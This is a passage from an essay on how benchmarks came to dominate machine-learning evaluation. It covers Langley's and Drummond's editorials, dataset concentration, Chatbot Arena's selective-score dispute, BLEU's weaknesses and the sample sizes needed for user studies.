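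Critics had reason to doubt that such results would hold up. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock the test data away, because anyone who checks a score repeatedly can end up fitting a model to the quirks of the test. Machine-learning researchers instead put the test data online and used it thousands of times. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks.

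Yet model rankings were stable across datasets. Hardt reports that the order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet, and that the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material designed to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in other ways. They trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

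The accuracy figures themselves did not carry over, even between similar datasets, so a benchmark of this kind can show which of two models is better but not how often the better one will fail in practice. An engineer choosing between designs mostly needs the ranking, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model at all needs to know its failure rate and what staff will do when it is wrong.

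Hardt's evidence is the best answer to the charge that benchmark progress was an illusion, but it consists entirely of comparisons between datasets, so it does not establish that people get better results with the higher-ranked model. Hardt also warns that rankings have become less dependable for language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, so one model may have seen more material resembling the test than another. Many benchmarks also now combine scores from a wide range of tasks, and adding a weak model to such a benchmark can change how the top models rank.

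### What the first journal asked for

Before benchmarks became dominant, machine learning researchers considered other kinds of evaluation. The field's first journal, *Machine Learning*, appeared in 1986. Its first editor, Pat Langley, then at Irvine, invited authors to evaluate their work by running experiments, proving theorems about an algorithm, or offering a psychological evaluation.

Psychological evaluation in this sense concerned people as learners, not as users. A minority of researchers judged programs by how well they explained human learning, and Langley (1986), in *Human and Machine Learning*, argued that more of the field should take this approach seriously. One of his examples was EPAM, Feigenbaum's model of how people memorise nonsense syllables, which sorted items through a branching series of tests. Its design influenced a later program, CLS, which led to ID3, a well-known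 practical method for learning decision trees from examples that had nothing to do with psychology.

Langley suggested other phenomena that programs might explain, such as why children learning English go through a stage of saying "foots" and "runned". He did not want the whole field to imitate people, and pointed out that aeroplanes are poor copies of birds but still useful. In his opening editorial he welcomed models of human learning but expected most papers to be about something else. Some researchers remained interested in human learning, and in 2008 NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held a workshop called *Machine learning meets human learning*.

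Some programs of the period worked directly with people. "Learning apprentices" learned by observing an expert at work, and other systems interviewed experts to extract their rules. But the expert's role was to teach the program. Neither the opening editorial nor Langley's later one on experiments asks authors to test whether people do their jobs better with a learning program than without it. If user studies had been an established part of machine learning, these editorials would probably have mentioned them.

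Langley's (1988) editorial, *Machine learning as an experimental science*, helped to make performance the field's main concern. Langley argued that since learning means improvement, researchers should measure whether a program improves by training it on one set of examples and testing it on another. He considered other qualities, such as how easily a person can understand what the program has learned, "not relevant unless accompanied by an improvement in performance".

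But Langley did not think a table of scores was enough. He wanted experiments to explain why a method worked and under what conditions, and his advice included the following:

- Compare the program with a simple-minded rival. If 90% of the examples belong to one category, a program can score 90% by always guessing that category, so a score of 91% is not impressive.
- Work out the best possible score. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a score of 69% may be close to the limit.
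- Remove one component at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain lesions, to find out which parts matter.
- Use artificial data to vary one condition, such as the amount of noise, while holding the rest constant.
- Plot a learning curve, which shows how performance changes as the program sees more examples.

Learning curves can show that one method does well with 50 examples while another overtakes it only after 5,000. According to Koch and Peterson, tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

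### Drummond's complaint

Eighteen years later Chris Drummond, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, concluded that the field had ignored most of the editorial. *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (Drummond, 2006) describes what had become the usual experiment. A researcher ran a new algorithm and an old one on some of the UCI datasets, reduced the performance of each to one number, and applied a statistical test to the difference. The algorithm that won on more datasets was considered better. Langley had expected machine learning to need such tests only occasionally.

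Drummond objected that a statistically significant difference can be trivially small. An improvement in accuracy from 90.0% to 90.2% would not be significant with a thousand test items but would be highly significant with a million. Comparisons between algorithms were also often unfair, because researchers tuned their own algorithm carefully and left the older one on its default settings.

The datasets themselves could also mislead. One UCI dataset, Splice, concerns the points in DNA where a cell cuts the genetic message and joins it up again. It has as many positive examples as negative ones, whereas in real DNA the ratio is nearer 1 to 20. Take a program that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of example:

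| | Equal numbers, as in Splice | 1 positive to 20 negatives, as in real DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of the program's positive findings that are false | 5% | 51% |

A biologist who followed up each positive finding would waste about half of that work, even though the accuracy is identical. Better metrics exist for this problem. Drummond recommended graphs that show both kinds of error separately, but he noticed that many researchers who adopted them soon reduced them to a single number again.

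Drummond's observation about understandability is his most relevant to the neglect of users. Early machine-learning researchers considered it very important that a person could follow a program's reasoning. Drummond attributes the later decline in interest at least partly to the lack of a way to measure this quality. If a paper needs a number to be published, researchers will tend to avoid qualities they have no way to measure.

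Researchers can, however, measure understandability by showing people the rules a program has learned, asking them to predict its next decision, and counting how often they are right. The field lacked a measure that a computer could calculate without any people. The decline of understandability is therefore the clearest case of machine learning researchers neglecting a human concern because they needed convenient scores.

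The case has weaknesses, however. Drummond was writing to persuade and did not count papers. Langley had already ranked understandability below performance in 1988, before the UCI repository made comparisons routine. He did so because plausible methods sometimes made a program worse, which was a good reason to measure performance first. Before concern for understandability declined, researchers had also mostly relied on their own judgement of it, since Drummond does not describe a tradition of testing it with users.

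### How benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, strengthened each other until hardly any alternatives were left in the field. A later version of their study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls the relationship a "symbiosis".

Benchmarks had made predictive accuracy the measure of success, and after 2012 researchers found they could raise it fairly reliably with larger networks and more data. Nobody could fully explain how the resulting models worked because they were so complicated, which made them harder to judge by mathematical theory or by how well they explained anything, so researchers relied more on benchmark scores. High scores then attracted more money for larger models.

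The process had critics inside the field. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), they compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers understood so little of why it worked. Yann LeCun, who had designed LeNet, replied furiously that rejecting methods that work because no theory explains them was like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. The methods worked well enough that LeCun had a point, but a critic of benchmarks could make the same comparison about researchers who study only what they can easily score.

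Koch and Peterson draw on 45 interviews with researchers, executives and officials, including people at DARPA and NIST who introduced the contests. They also used Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford and old editorials from *AI Magazine*. As a quantitative check, they searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI. The estimated rate of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level.

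The counts show that deep learning came to dominate, but not why. Faster chips and larger datasets arrived at the same time, and Koch and Peterson themselves give both a large role. Deep learning might have succeeded under any system of evaluation that valued accuracy. The number of papers on other methods also stayed level. Koch and Peterson reasonably treat this as a decline because the field as a whole was growing so fast, but it means that researchers mostly added deep learning to what they were already doing.

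In the 1990s and 2000s, benchmarks did not narrow the field. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all competed on the same tests, and each was popular for some years. Researchers still cared about theory, simplicity and the amount of data a method needed. Benchmarks became dominant only when one method could keep winning by growing larger and a few companies could pay for that growth.

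### From lost methods to missing users

Koch and Peterson regret the loss of variety in methods. They think accuracy crowded out values such as parsimony, efficiency and explainability, which are mostly qualities of a model or a theory. They do not include benefit to users among the values they describe in early AI, whose researchers had relied on "toy problems" such as small puzzles and simulated blocks. Their work therefore does not provide the count of earlier user studies needed to show that benchmarks displaced them.

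Part of it could come from checking how many of the same 90,000 papers report such a study. But the collection begins in 1993, six years after the first speech contest, so it would miss any decline the early contests caused. A full count would have to include the human factors work of the 1980s and the conferences on human-computer interaction, in case the studies had moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. It would also need a comparison with text retrieval, where experiments with searchers continued alongside shared tests.

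From the present evidence, benchmarks more likely kept user studies out of machine learning than replaced existing ones. The need for such studies grew in the 2000s and 2010s, when learning algorithms moved from the laboratory into search engines, social media and other products that millions of people used. By then researchers had benchmarks, which were cheap, quick and widely trusted, so anyone who proposed to spend months testing a system with people had to explain why a benchmark score was not enough.

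## How benchmark scores shape papers, careers and funding

Critics of machine learning describe its incentives as a loop. Reviewers reward papers with high benchmark scores because the scores are quick to check. Researchers choose projects that will produce high scores, and their students learn to do the same. Funders and companies see rising scores as progress and pay for more of the work that raises them. User studies fit poorly into this loop because their results take longer to obtain and are harder to compare across studies.

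Some parts of the loop have much better evidence than others. Researchers have counted what papers measure and which datasets they use, but claims about reviewers and students rest mostly on experience and argument.

### What reviewers can check

Few people can judge a machine-learning paper in depth. In the AIhub interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), the sociologist Bernard Koch guesses that for a given task, perhaps five graduate students can read a paper and its code and assess the work in detail. Everyone else can see whether the score beats the previous best. Koch, who later wrote the history of benchmarks with Peterson, thinks this partly explains why the field grew so fast, since researchers could put a paper online and show progress without waiting for peer review or agreement about theory.

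Reviewers have more to judge in a user study than in a benchmark paper, including who took part, whether the tasks were realistic and whether other participants would have behaved differently. They also can't rerun the study to check.

It is less clear how strictly reviewers insist on a top score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, mention that a reviewer may reject a model that is not state of the art. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, note that some reviewers consider a state-of-the-art result necessary. Neither paper measured how often this happens. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that reviewers tend to mistake size and complexity for depth, which makes it hard to publish a simple idea tested on a small model, but also gives no counts. Someone could test the claims about top scores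 by sending reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with the top score and one with a score just below it.

### What papers measure

There is firmer evidence about what researchers put in their papers. For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues sampled 200 papers published at leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, half on language and half on computer vision. They recorded which metrics each paper used, where its test data came from and how it analysed its results.

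Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 tested it on data drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Only 53 used data from a different distribution, and some of those did both. Just 31 reported whether the differences between models were statistically significant, although Drummond had complained in 2006 that researchers relied too heavily on significance tests. Twenty-six gave error bars or some other measure of variation, and none analysed fairness.

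Hutchinson and colleagues think such tests suit one purpose, which is to find out whether one learning algorithm is better than another. They are less suitable for deciding whether to use a model somewhere in particular. Suppose a hospital wants to know what would happen if its nurses used a translation system. An accuracy score answers the question only under six assumptions:

- Only the direct consequences of using the system matter, and not how its makers built it or whether patients accept it.
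- The consequences depend on nothing except the inputs, the system's outputs and the correct answers.
- Once the system has produced an output, researchers can ignore the input. They therefore don't check whether the system does worse with older patients or with instructions for dangerous drugs.
- A single number can express the effect on each patient, and an average can express the effect on all of them.
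- All errors are equally bad.
- The test data resemble what this hospital's nurses and patients will say.

Researchers often drop one or two of these assumptions. A fairness test, for example, compares results for different groups of people, and a robustness test uses unfamiliar data. But as long as researchers assume that only inputs, outputs and correct answers matter, even an evaluation with better data and a better metric will leave out the nurse who spots an error or the patient who nods without understanding.

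To study how researchers justify their work, Birhane and colleagues took the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence. Ninety-six of the papers presented performance as a merit of the work, most often by showing an improvement over earlier methods on some metric. Sixty-eight mentioned no societal need, and only four explained rigorously how the research would meet one. Two mentioned possible negative effects of the work.

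Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose famous papers because other researchers imitate them, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary papers. Pairs of annotators independently read 40% of the papers and agreed substantially on whether a paper discussed social needs and harms, but only moderately on which values it expressed. The newest papers date from 2019, and NeurIPS has since introduced an ethics checklist that asks authors to consider social implications.

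The study offers indirect evidence about what reviewers value. Authors write conference papers to win reviewers' approval, so what they emphasise indicates what they think reviewers want. Evidently they thought reviewers wanted better scores and did not mind if a paper didn't discuss society at all.

Neither study counted papers that tested a system with users. Hutchinson and colleagues had no category for it, so a paper with a user study would look the same in their results as one without. Wang's more recent count covers only papers about tests of language models, and it counts human judges, not users. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the study of values to many more fields by using software to read abstracts. But when Birhane and colleagues tried keyword searches and simple classifiers, these methods missed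 subtle values and were biased towards those that were easy to identify. An abstract may well also omit a small user study that the authors did not consider their main result. A count limited to machine-learning conferences would miss any studies that reviewers' preferences had pushed towards conferences on human-computer interaction.

### Why researchers reuse the same datasets

A score is useful for comparison only if other researchers have used the same dataset. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined how far this concentrates research on the same datasets. They grouped papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to datasets, by task, such as recognising faces or judging the sentiment of a text. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers and 133 tasks.

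Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median for a task was 0.60, the value a task would have if researchers had used one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task's research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller in language research.

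Researchers also borrowed many of their datasets from other tasks. In more than half of the task communities, borrowed datasets accounted for at least 57.8% of dataset use, even though most communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed. In image generation, the most extreme example, only about 7% of papers evaluated their systems on datasets made for that task.

Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. This gives those institutions considerable influence over what other researchers study. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight most-used face recognition datasets. The creators of two of the eight later withdrew them, in one case over serious ethical violations.

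Koch and colleagues do not regard all of this as a fault. Large datasets are expensive, and some require data that few institutions have, such as medical records. A community also has to use a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is good. The catalogue relies partly on volunteers and covers recent papers best. In the interview, Koch said the study measured how concentrated research was, not whether the concentration had done harm.

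Koch also gave a social reason for it. A researcher who knows of a better-suited dataset may still choose the famous one, because reviewers and readers will take the paper more seriously. A new dataset has no earlier scores to beat. User studies share this disadvantage, since a result from one group of nurses is hard to rank against one from another.

A popular format can also make a dubious question look respectable. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes a German competition in which systems had to reproduce a ranking of students by IQ and school grades from short texts the students had written. The competition could produce a winner even if such texts contain too little information to judge intelligence, or if it is wrong to judge people this way.

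### What a leaderboard leaves out

Leaderboards can reward the wrong thing even when the scores are accurate. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky explain this using utility, the economic term for the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treat both leaderboards and practitioners, who choose models for practical use, as consumers of models, though they admit that this is artificial for leaderboards. A model's value to a leaderboard depends only on its rank, while its value to a practitioner depends on accuracy, speed, size, energy use and other qualities.

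They give the example of three models that score 78%, 81% and 92%. A practitioner might be delighted with a small, fast model that scores 85%, but researchers have little reason to build one for the leaderboard, because it would be far behind the leader. Any gain in accuracy is worth something to the practitioner, but it counts on the leaderboard only if the model moves up a place.

Most leaderboards also ignore the cost of running a model, so a model can come first even if it is too large for most people to use. Greater robustness to unusual inputs doesn't raise a model's rank on a typical leaderboard, and neither does working equally well for everyone.

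The argument depends only on the assumption that practitioners would never object to a faster, cheaper or more accurate model, all else being equal. But it does not show how strongly leaderboards influence researchers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves mention DistilBERT, a language model that is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT but keeps 97% of its performance. Its developers had reasons to make it that did not come from a leaderboard.

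Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures for size, speed and energy use, so that practitioners can re-rank the models by their own priorities. These figures would help a company choose a model, but none of them requires testing with users. They also suggest asking people what they would give up for a better model, which is closer to a study of users. They cite work on speech translation that examined how much accuracy users would trade for a shorter delay.

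### Publishing only the best score

Developers can also improve their position on a leaderboard by choosing which scores to publish. The best-documented dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between pairs of models. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model at once without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

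Every score depends partly on luck in who votes and what they ask. A developer that tests many versions of a model and keeps the highest scorer will therefore tend to pick one that was lucky, and its score can overstate its strength. If ten identical copies of a model receive independent scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points above the model's true strength.

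Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them could be chance. That is true, but a developer exploits such chance differences by publishing only the best result.

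The operators' better answer is that votes cast after a model's release should correct an inflated score. The luck that raised the score in testing doesn't carry over to new votes, so the score should fall back towards the model's true strength. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as more votes came in. Simulations by Singh and colleagues produced much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The results also depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which Singh and colleagues had to assume. The effect on a long-established score is probably small, but inflation could still matter in the first days after a release, when the model gets the most publicity.

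The programmer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first public reply had ignored the main problem. Letting companies test dozens of models and publish only the best one's score gives them a reason to game the leaderboard and hides the other versions' results from the public.

Even when luck plays no part, private testing helps a company find the version that voters like best, which may not be the one that helps them most. It also gives the company many of the visitors' requests. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as the judge. But Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard's results correlate very closely with the Arena's.

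Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers who made the criticism worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Chatbot Arena relies on the judgements of real visitors, but involving people in an evaluation does not remove the incentive to chase a score if the result is still a single public ranking.

### Students, companies and funders

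There is least evidence about what students learn. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) quotes Mark Liberman, who describes repeated training and testing as a "gambling game" that researchers find "addictive". A doctoral student who needs publications has an obvious reason to prefer such quick feedback to months of work with participants. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks the field should encourage junior researchers in particular to start from an idea about how a system works and design a small experiment to test it. But these are observations and advice, and finding out what students learn would require following their choice of projects over several years.

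Companies use benchmark scores to advertise progress. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt observes that chief executives present their results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. Companies have also become more involved in research. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of influential papers they studied with an author at a company rose from 24% for 2008 and 2009 to 55% for 2018 and 2019. Performance was already a dominant value in the earlier papers, so this rise doesn't show that companies caused the emphasis on scores.

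Campolo traces computer benchmarks to the 1960s, when customers needed to compare expensive machines and justify buying one. Those tests often measured how long a computer took to complete a task similar to the customer's own. The MMLU score is much less closely related to anything a shareholder's company might sell.

DARPA once used contest scores to decide whom to pay. It is harder to tell how much scores influence grants today. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* lists the relationship between stated values and funding as a subject for future work.

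Some researchers doubt that rising benchmark scores are a good guide to what AI will do for people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI could transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. If they are right, a company could double its score on a benchmark with little change in its customers' work, and funders would learn more from studying those customers than from the score. The article sets out the position of a new research organisation but does not test it, although one of the organisation's aims is to gather evidence about human and organisational bottlenecks.

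### Scores as training targets

An automatic score can also shape a model directly, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. This method suits code and mathematics because a computer can run the code or check the answer. The method is harder to apply to a task such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

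Some evidence suggests that models improve unevenly as a result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises recent tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The length of tasks that leading models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, had been doubling about every four months. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

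Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the article on bottlenecks, told reporters that the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. If developers improve what they can score automatically, one would expect this pattern. It doesn't prove that the need for a score causes the weakness, because designing a useful evaluation may be harder than writing code. Models may also improve at open-ended tasks without much direct training on them.

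The usual response to a weakness in benchmarks is to build another benchmark. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note that leading models still fail at simple tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. They blame the design of evaluations, which mostly measure how hard a problem a model can solve, not how dependably it solves easy ones. The five best models answered 96–98% of the new benchmark's questions correctly on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions.

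This is an improvement, because anyone relying on a model needs to know how often it fails at easy tasks. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, released the test with a public leaderboard, so developers can now compete on dependability as well. Finding out whether people notice the remaining errors, or are harmed by them, still requires a different kind of study.

### The case for fast comparison

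Supporters of benchmarks think the same incentives explain why machine learning has made so much progress. The statistician David Donoho wrote in 2017, in a passage that Campolo quotes, that the fields where machine learning had succeeded were essentially those where researchers systematically used the common task framework. Koch and colleagues, who are critical of how researchers use benchmarks, also describe their advantages. One well-funded institution can pay for a dataset and let everyone else use it. Shared software makes it easy to test a new method, and a single agreed measure lets researchers see quickly whether it is an improvement. A good idea from an unknown group can therefore spread without a long argument about whether it works.

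Another explanation for Donoho's observation is that tasks with clear right answers are easier to turn into benchmarks and may also be easier for machines to learn. In that case, the successful fields would have shared tests partly because their problems were suitable, and the same method would do less for a problem such as helping a patient make a decision. But this can't be the whole explanation, because speech recognition had clear right answers in the 1960s too, and researchers made little verifiable progress until they began to test their systems on the same recordings.

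Hardt's more specific defence is that model rankings stay stable across datasets. Hardt accepts that researchers game benchmarks, that benchmarks perpetuate biases and that the people who label the data rarely share in the profits. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because reusing the test data should have ruined them, yet ImageNet supported real improvements in models for nearly a decade of intense competition.

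An experiment by Ben Recht, co-author of the comparison with alchemy, helps explain why the ranking of models is more dependable than their scores. Paullada and colleagues describe how Recht's team rebuilt ImageNet by following the original instructions as closely as possible. The new dataset still differed from the old one, mainly because of small choices in how to combine several people's labels for the same picture. Such choices can make the whole test harder, which lowers every model's score without necessarily changing which model is best.

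Benchmark rankings were so dependable that researchers in the 2010s had little reason to run a user study after each change to an image classifier. Leaving user studies to product developers was defensible, provided that someone did test the products.

The defence is weaker for today's language models, because their training data may have prepared some of them better than others for the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same relevant material before comparing them. This should make the ranking fairer, but people use the models as companies release them, without the extra training, so the top-ranked model may not be the one that serves them best.

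## Why user studies cost more, and what was used in their place

Anyone who wants to know whether the top-ranked model also serves people best has to test it with people, and a small difference between two models takes a great many people to detect. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group to compare two success rates:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with the two systems. Researchers usually set z₁ at 1.96, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and z₂ at 0.84, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

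Suppose 60% of patients understand their prescription with one translation system and 65% with another. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 patients per system. Researchers can easily detect the same five-point gap with a benchmark of 10,000 items. The standard error of the difference, or how much it would typically vary by chance, is about 0.7 percentage points, so the gap is about seven standard errors. Researchers usually accept two as evidence of a real difference.

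| Success rates compared | People needed per group | Same gap on 10,000 test items, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 32 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 15 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 7 |
| 60% and 61% | 37,500 | 1.4 |

Cost is therefore a good reason not to run a user study after every small improvement to a model, but a weaker reason never to run one, because 160 patients in all are enough to detect a 20-point difference. Small studies can miss smaller effects that still matter. Hibbs and colleagues had 121 readers for their two cancer booklets, about 60 in each group, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a rise in understanding from 15% to 37% and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

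### Costs outside the formula

The formula applies when each participant supplies one independent result. Researchers can give each person several tasks instead, but results from the same person tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.2, four tasks per person give as much information as about 2.5 independent results, so comparing 60% with 65% still takes about 590 people per group.

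For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria act as customers of an AI shop assistant, and allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, the comparison above would take about 740 hours of participants' time.

Some groups were hard to recruit. Seshadri and colleagues wanted about 40 people per group, but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. In Nigeria, where their usual recruitment platform had limited availability, they relied on participants to refer other people.

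Models also go out of date during a study. One model the team considered was retired in October 2025. The model they tested, GPT-4o, dated from May 2024 and was about 20 months old when the paper appeared. They chose it partly because newer models' training data might have included the test tasks, so working with people was not the only reason the model was old.

University researchers usually need an ethics board's approval before they can start a user study. Because people improve with practice, a participant who tries two systems may do better with whichever comes second, so researchers have to vary the order. They also can't reuse a participant who has already learned the answer.

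The result of a user study also depends on the interface. If nurses miss a wrong number because the screen shows it in small print, larger print could change the result even if the model stayed the same. A hospital would want to know that, but a researcher comparing two models would see it as interference.

### When real users are the cheaper option

The costs look different for a service that already has users. In *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, Microsoft researchers Radlinski and Craswell (2010) examined how many searches by real users it takes to match the reliability of a test with human judges. They compared five pairs of ranking methods from a large commercial search engine.

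For the traditional test, trained judges rated the top ten results for about 12,000 queries on a five-point scale, and standard metrics turned the ratings into scores. For the test with users, the search engine combined the results of two ranking methods into one list. It alternated between the methods, adding the highest-ranked remaining result from each, with a coin toss to decide which went first. The method whose results attracted more clicks won that search. This technique, called interleaving, lets each user compare two methods without knowing it.

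About 50,000 searches with clicks were enough to identify the better ranking 95% of the time. The traditional test needed about 5,000 judged queries to be as reliable when the two methods differed substantially, and more than 10,000 when they differed only slightly. One judged query was therefore as informative as about ten searches with clicks in the first case and fewer than five in the second.

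But the judges had to rate up to ten results per query for each method, while the people searching were using the engine anyway. Radlinski and Craswell concluded that tests based on usage are far cheaper for a system with real users. They also estimated that tens to hundreds of regular users could supply enough searches, which would make the method feasible for universities. The main advantage of judged queries is that researchers can reuse them, whereas clicks on one pair of rankings may not help evaluate the next.

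The two approaches mostly agreed. The correlation between clicks and the best judge-based metric was 0.88, but this is based on only five comparisons. One of these tested a small change to the engine's settings. Clicks favoured the version that the developers had expected to be worse, while two of the three judge-based metrics leaned towards the other version.

A click is only a proxy, a cheaper substitute for measuring what researchers want to know, because people also click on results that turn out to be useless. Researchers without a live service have relied on proxies further removed from users.

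### Similarity to a reference text

BLEU, the metric that gave a tenfold overdose the same score as a harmless abbreviation, takes no account of who will read the translation or why. Its inventors introduced it in 2002 because human evaluation was slow and expensive. Its scores correlated with people's judgements of five Chinese-to-English systems, which gave them some evidence that it worked.

A few years later, papers routinely claimed better translation because of a higher BLEU score, without printing any translations. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, a 2006 critique by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, showed that nonsense can score as high as a sensible translation. BLEU counts matching runs of words but ignores their order. One 18-word translation could be cut into pieces and rearranged in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score.

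The failure also occurred in practice. In a 2005 competition that NIST ran, human raters gave first place to an entry that came sixth of seven by BLEU. It was the only entry in which people worked with the machine. English speakers who knew no Arabic chose among machine-made phrases and edited the result.

The other six entries were fully automatic and built in similar ways. Among those six, BLEU scores accounted for 87% of the variation in raters' scores for meaning, but 14% when the edited entry was included. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of the same type. They advised against it for comparing systems that use very different strategies, because it also badly underrated a rule-based translator. Some researchers may have given up on useful ideas, such as making more use of grammar, because those ideas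 did not raise the BLEU score.

Recent results confirm that similarity metrics are much better at ranking systems than at judging individual translations. *Hy-MT3* (2026), by the Tencent Hunyuan Team, reprints results from the latest competition at WMT, the main machine translation conference. On measures where 1 means perfect agreement with people, a variant of BLEU scored 0.885 for comparing whole systems but only 0.566 for comparing translations of single passages. The best official entry, a language model used as a judge, scored 0.924 and 0.736.

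BLEU is less reliable for some languages. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that BLEU ranked translations from Spanish into Esperanto little better than chance, although it did moderately well in the other direction. Newer metrics trained to predict human ratings did better in both directions.

But even learned metrics can be unreliable on single passages. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that three of them picked the translation people preferred in only 56–58% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Such a metric could still help a company choose a translation system, because errors on single passages tend to average out over a large test, but a pharmacist could not rely on it to decide whether to hand over a particular translated label.

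Developers can also have a system write several versions of a sentence and submit the one that a quality metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that do this, and said that a ranking by human raters would replace the automatic one. Machine translation researchers thus adopted automatic scores but kept human evaluation, though by raters rather than users.

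### Votes between two answers

Voting on websites such as Chatbot Arena comes closer to a user study, because visitors bring their own requests. But a visitor who asks about a drug dose can vote for the clearer answer and never learn that it was wrong.

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider such votes unsuitable for assessing reasoning because they are subjective. A visitor who asks for a proof may be unable to tell which of two long proofs is correct. The objection is weaker for a request such as a birthday poem, where the visitor's taste is most of what matters.

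People's ratings can also depend on what they have heard about a product. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an experiment that varied how the model was framed for participants, concluded that users' ratings reflect expectations more than performance. This is a serious problem for satisfaction surveys, but less of one for Chatbot Arena, which hides the models' names until the visitor has voted.

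Individual judgements are noisy, even among professionals. The Tencent team had ten annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English on a 100-point scale. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points. When the team compared pairs of translations, individual annotators agreed with an expert standard 54.7% of the time on average.

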